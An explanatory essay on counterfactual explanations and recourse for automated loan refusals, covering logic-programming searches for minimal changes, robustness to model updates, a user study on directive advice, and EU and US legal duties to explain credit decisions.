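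The equations are hard to get. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) assumes that the true causal model is unknown, and so works with probabilities. A learned theory doesn't supply the equations either, because it shows how the lender's decision depends on the facts about Jan, but not how those facts depend on each other.

The difficulty of making a change also differs between people with identical records. Another applicant with Ana's record but no rich aunt would have the same two minimal changes but fewer ways to make them. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) examines this kind of inequality, which can exist even when a system treats everyone's facts the same way. The guarantor clause seems especially likely to produce this inequality, because few people without rich relatives can use the clause.

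### Computing counterfactuals from logical rules

When the decision rules are already written as a logic program, a second program can search for changes that would reverse a decision. *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (2020) describes such a program in answer set programming (ASP). It starts with the applicant's original facts and a list of the values each fact could take. It replaces values with others from the list until the refusal becomes an approval, then reports which values changed.

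For Ana, one search path might set missed payments to 1 and stop. Another might set them to 2, be refused again, and continue. The lender would want to keep only the minimal changes.

Bertossi (2020), in *An ASP-Based Approach to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*, argues that this approach makes it much easier to add knowledge about the subject than a conventional program does. In ASP, a rule with nothing before the `:-` forbids whatever comes after it. A lender that never deletes missed payments could add one line:

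```
:- fewer_missed_payments(X), never_deletes(lender).
```

Every solution that relied on reducing the number of missed payments would then disappear, leaving Ana with the guarantor.

*Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP* (2025) goes further, using s(CASP), the system that can print a proof of Ana's refusal. The method first uses the rules to find a state in which the person would get the desired decision. It then solves a planning problem, looking for actions that lead from the refused state to the approved one.

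For Ana, the goal could be "high income, fewer than two missed payments", because s(CASP) can work with inequalities as well as single values. The plan would be to make up one payment and then another. Cal's plan for a high income might be to finish a course before applying for a better job, because the job requires the course.

The advantage of explicit rules is clearest here. The program searches the same clauses that will decide Ana's next application, so a change that works in the search will also work at the lender, if the facts and the clauses stay as assumed. With a surrogate, the change might not work at the lender. If boosted trees had refused Ana for changing jobs and the loan theory were only a surrogate for them, a search of the theory would lead her to pay £600 to clear her arrears, and she would be refused again.

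But the learned theory does not include rules for *actions*. It has no clauses about courses, aunts or how long the lender keeps its records, so people would have to write them by hand.

### When the advice goes wrong

The lender's rules may change before Ana reapplies. Suppose she makes up two payments and reapplies in six months, but the lender has since retrained its system, which now counts a single missed payment as arrears. She still has one missed payment, so the lender refuses her again.

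Cheap advice is particularly vulnerable to this, because minimising cost tends to put people only just on the right side of a cut-off. One remedy is to require that the action work under every theory h in a set H that the lender might plausibly be using by then:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to h(x + a) = approve for every h in H

If H contains versions of the loan theory with cut-offs of one, two and three missed payments, Ana's cheapest action that works under all of them is to ask her aunt, which costs £800. Making up all three payments would also work but costs £900. Asking her aunt costs £200 more than making up two payments, previously her cheapest action, but protects her against a different cut-off. The lender could save her the £200 by promising to apply the old clauses to anyone who returns within a year, which is easy to do with only three clauses to keep on file.

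**Some actions change the decision without reducing the risk.** Ana could borrow £600 from a payday lender to make up the two payments. The theory would then approve her, although she would owe more. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) proposes recommending only actions that improve the underlying outcome as well as the prediction. For Ana, these would be actions that make her more likely to repay.

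It can be hard to tell which actions qualify. If Ana missed payments because she forgot them, setting up a direct debit would reduce the risk. If her bank mishandled the payments, correcting the record wouldn't change the risk, but she should still get the loan. If her aunt guarantees the loan, Ana is no more likely to repay, but the lender loses less if she doesn't because her aunt has taken on the risk.

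**People game the rules.** Someone who has read the guarantor clause could persuade a friend to sign with no intention of paying, or submit a borrowed payslip. If enough people did this, the lender's records would contain many guaranteed loans that nobody repaid. When the lender next trained its system on repayments, the learner might drop the guarantor clause, and honest applicants like Fay would lose their only route to a loan.

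This is the usual argument for keeping rules secret, but it applies much more to some facts than to others. A person who pays every bill on time because the lender rewards it is not cheating. A lender worried about fake guarantors could check their income with their employers and still publish the clause.

### What people want from advice, and what they do with it

Singh, Tim Miller and colleagues tested whether people prefer what they call *directive* explanations, which recommend actions as well as describing the facts that would have led to a different decision.

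The researchers trained a model on records from Lending Club, an American loan company, and picked 15 customers. The model refused nine of them, including Evan, who earned $30,000 and would have got his loan with an income above $42,000. For each customer, participants ranked three explanations. One gave only the facts that would have changed the decision. Another added a specific action, such as paying off a car loan, and the third added a general one, such as reducing total debt. The researchers padded the explanation that gave no advice so that all three were about the same length.

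Seventy people took part online. The researchers dropped 16 who gave poor or missing reasons for their choices, leaving 54 people and 810 rankings.

| Explanation | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and a specific action | 49% | 22% |
| Facts and a general action | 26% | 26% |
| Facts only | 25% | 52% |

On average, people ranked the specific action first for 7.3 of the 15 customers and the facts alone first for 3.7. The preference for specific actions was statistically significant (p < 0.001), including in a test that accounted for each person having ranked 15 sets of explanations.

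Evan's case was an exception. The suggested actions were to change jobs, find a second job or get a promotion, which many participants found condescending or impolite. "Telling someone to get a better job is easier said than done", one wrote. Cal would also need a higher income, and might prefer a letter that just gave the figure. The other three cases in which people most often chose the facts alone were approvals, so the customer had nothing to put right.

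The participants played loan officers choosing what to send to a customer. They had not been refused a loan themselves, so the study measures what people think is suitable for others. The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand, using common financial advice, and a program might produce worse ones.

Preferring advice also doesn't mean acting on it. Ana could like a letter that told her to make up two payments and still not have the £600 to do so. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has run an experiment on explaining AI credit decisions, and *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (FCA, 2025) describes its scenarios and questions. Answers to such questions can show what people understand or intend, but not what they later do.

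To measure whether people act on explanations, a lender could randomly send each refused applicant one of two letters. A year later, it would compare how many people in each group had followed the advice, reapplied, got a loan and kept up the payments. The last two figures matter most, because a letter could persuade many people to spend money on changes that didn't help them.

### What European law requires

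Ana may be entitled to an explanation even if the lender does not want to give one. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what this phrase means in case C-203/22.

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that anything more was a trade secret. Yet the information it gave her showed her credit as very good.

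The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must be given even when the system is complicated. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The main purpose is to let people give their side and contest the decision. The CJEU added that, for profiling like CK's, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

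This fits a rule learner well, but giving applicants the three clauses as code would probably not satisfy the court, because most can't read Prolog. A full proof comes close to the step-by-step description that the court considered inadequate, though Ana's is short. A plain translation of the clauses with Ana's own facts would have a good chance of satisfying the court, and so would her two minimal changes. A surrogate's rules would have a more basic problem, since they are not the principles the lender applied.

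The judgment also covers trade secrets and other people's data. A company that wants to withhold either must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An explanation from the loan theory could easily reveal another person's data. The guarantor clause fails for Hal because his guarantor, Ida, has a low income, and she may never have told him that.

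Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask for a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision seriously affects them and an organisation based it on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess credit. Unlike the GDPR right, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated.

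Its starting date is awkward because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the sections that define high-risk systems and set out most of the related duties apply to systems of this kind only from 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses.

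Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed sections, so it seems to apply from the general date of 2 August 2026. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies them as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that it owes Ana nothing under Article 86 before then.

Once the right takes full effect, the clauses alone would not satisfy it. They don't describe the system's role, such as whether a loan officer looked at the file or could overrule the advice. The Act also may not cover the system at all, because its preamble excludes systems that run on rules written solely by people. The same three clauses might therefore be covered if a program learned them from records, but not if a manager typed them in.

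### What US law requires

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and from Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice. The official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, explains what counts as a reason. A lender can cite only factors that it actually considered, which is why one using the rule list couldn't cite Jan's income. The other main points are:

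- The lender must include every principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with credit. The commentary's example is the age of a car.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- If one factor leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name it.
- The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

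The CFPB had gone further in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which told lenders they could not use algorithms too complex for them to give accurate reasons. It also warned that explanations added afterwards only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to check them. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

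The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific reasons. Liput's trade column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reports a new "Circular 2026-03" with the same requirement, but the column's description matches the 2022 circular so closely that the number may be a mistake. The bureau did amend Regulation B in 2026, but the main changes listed in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) concern discrimination and special lending programmes, not refusal notices.

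Sending Ana the three clauses would probably not meet the US requirement, because she would have to work out her own reasons from the lender's general policy. Two short phrases, "missed payments" and "no guarantor with high income", would probably meet it. But the lender could legally leave out the cut-off, so Ana might not learn whether she had to make up one payment, two or all three.

A lender that runs the loan theory could easily do better than this. A letter to Ana might read:

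> Our automated system refused your application, and no member of staff changed its decision. The system checked your income, your missed payments and whether you have a guarantor. Your income is high enough, but our records show three missed payments and no guarantor. You would have got the loan with at most one missed payment, or with a guarantor who has a high income. We stop counting a missed payment once you make it up. If our records are wrong, or you disagree with the decision, you can call us and a loan officer will look at your application again.

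Most of this comes directly from the clauses and Ana's proof, but the lender has to supply the sentences about staff, record-keeping and the phone call. The lender could also say how long the offer stands, though US law doesn't appear to require this. Even for a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan, the CFPB's commentary doesn't require the lender to keep the offer open for any particular length of time.
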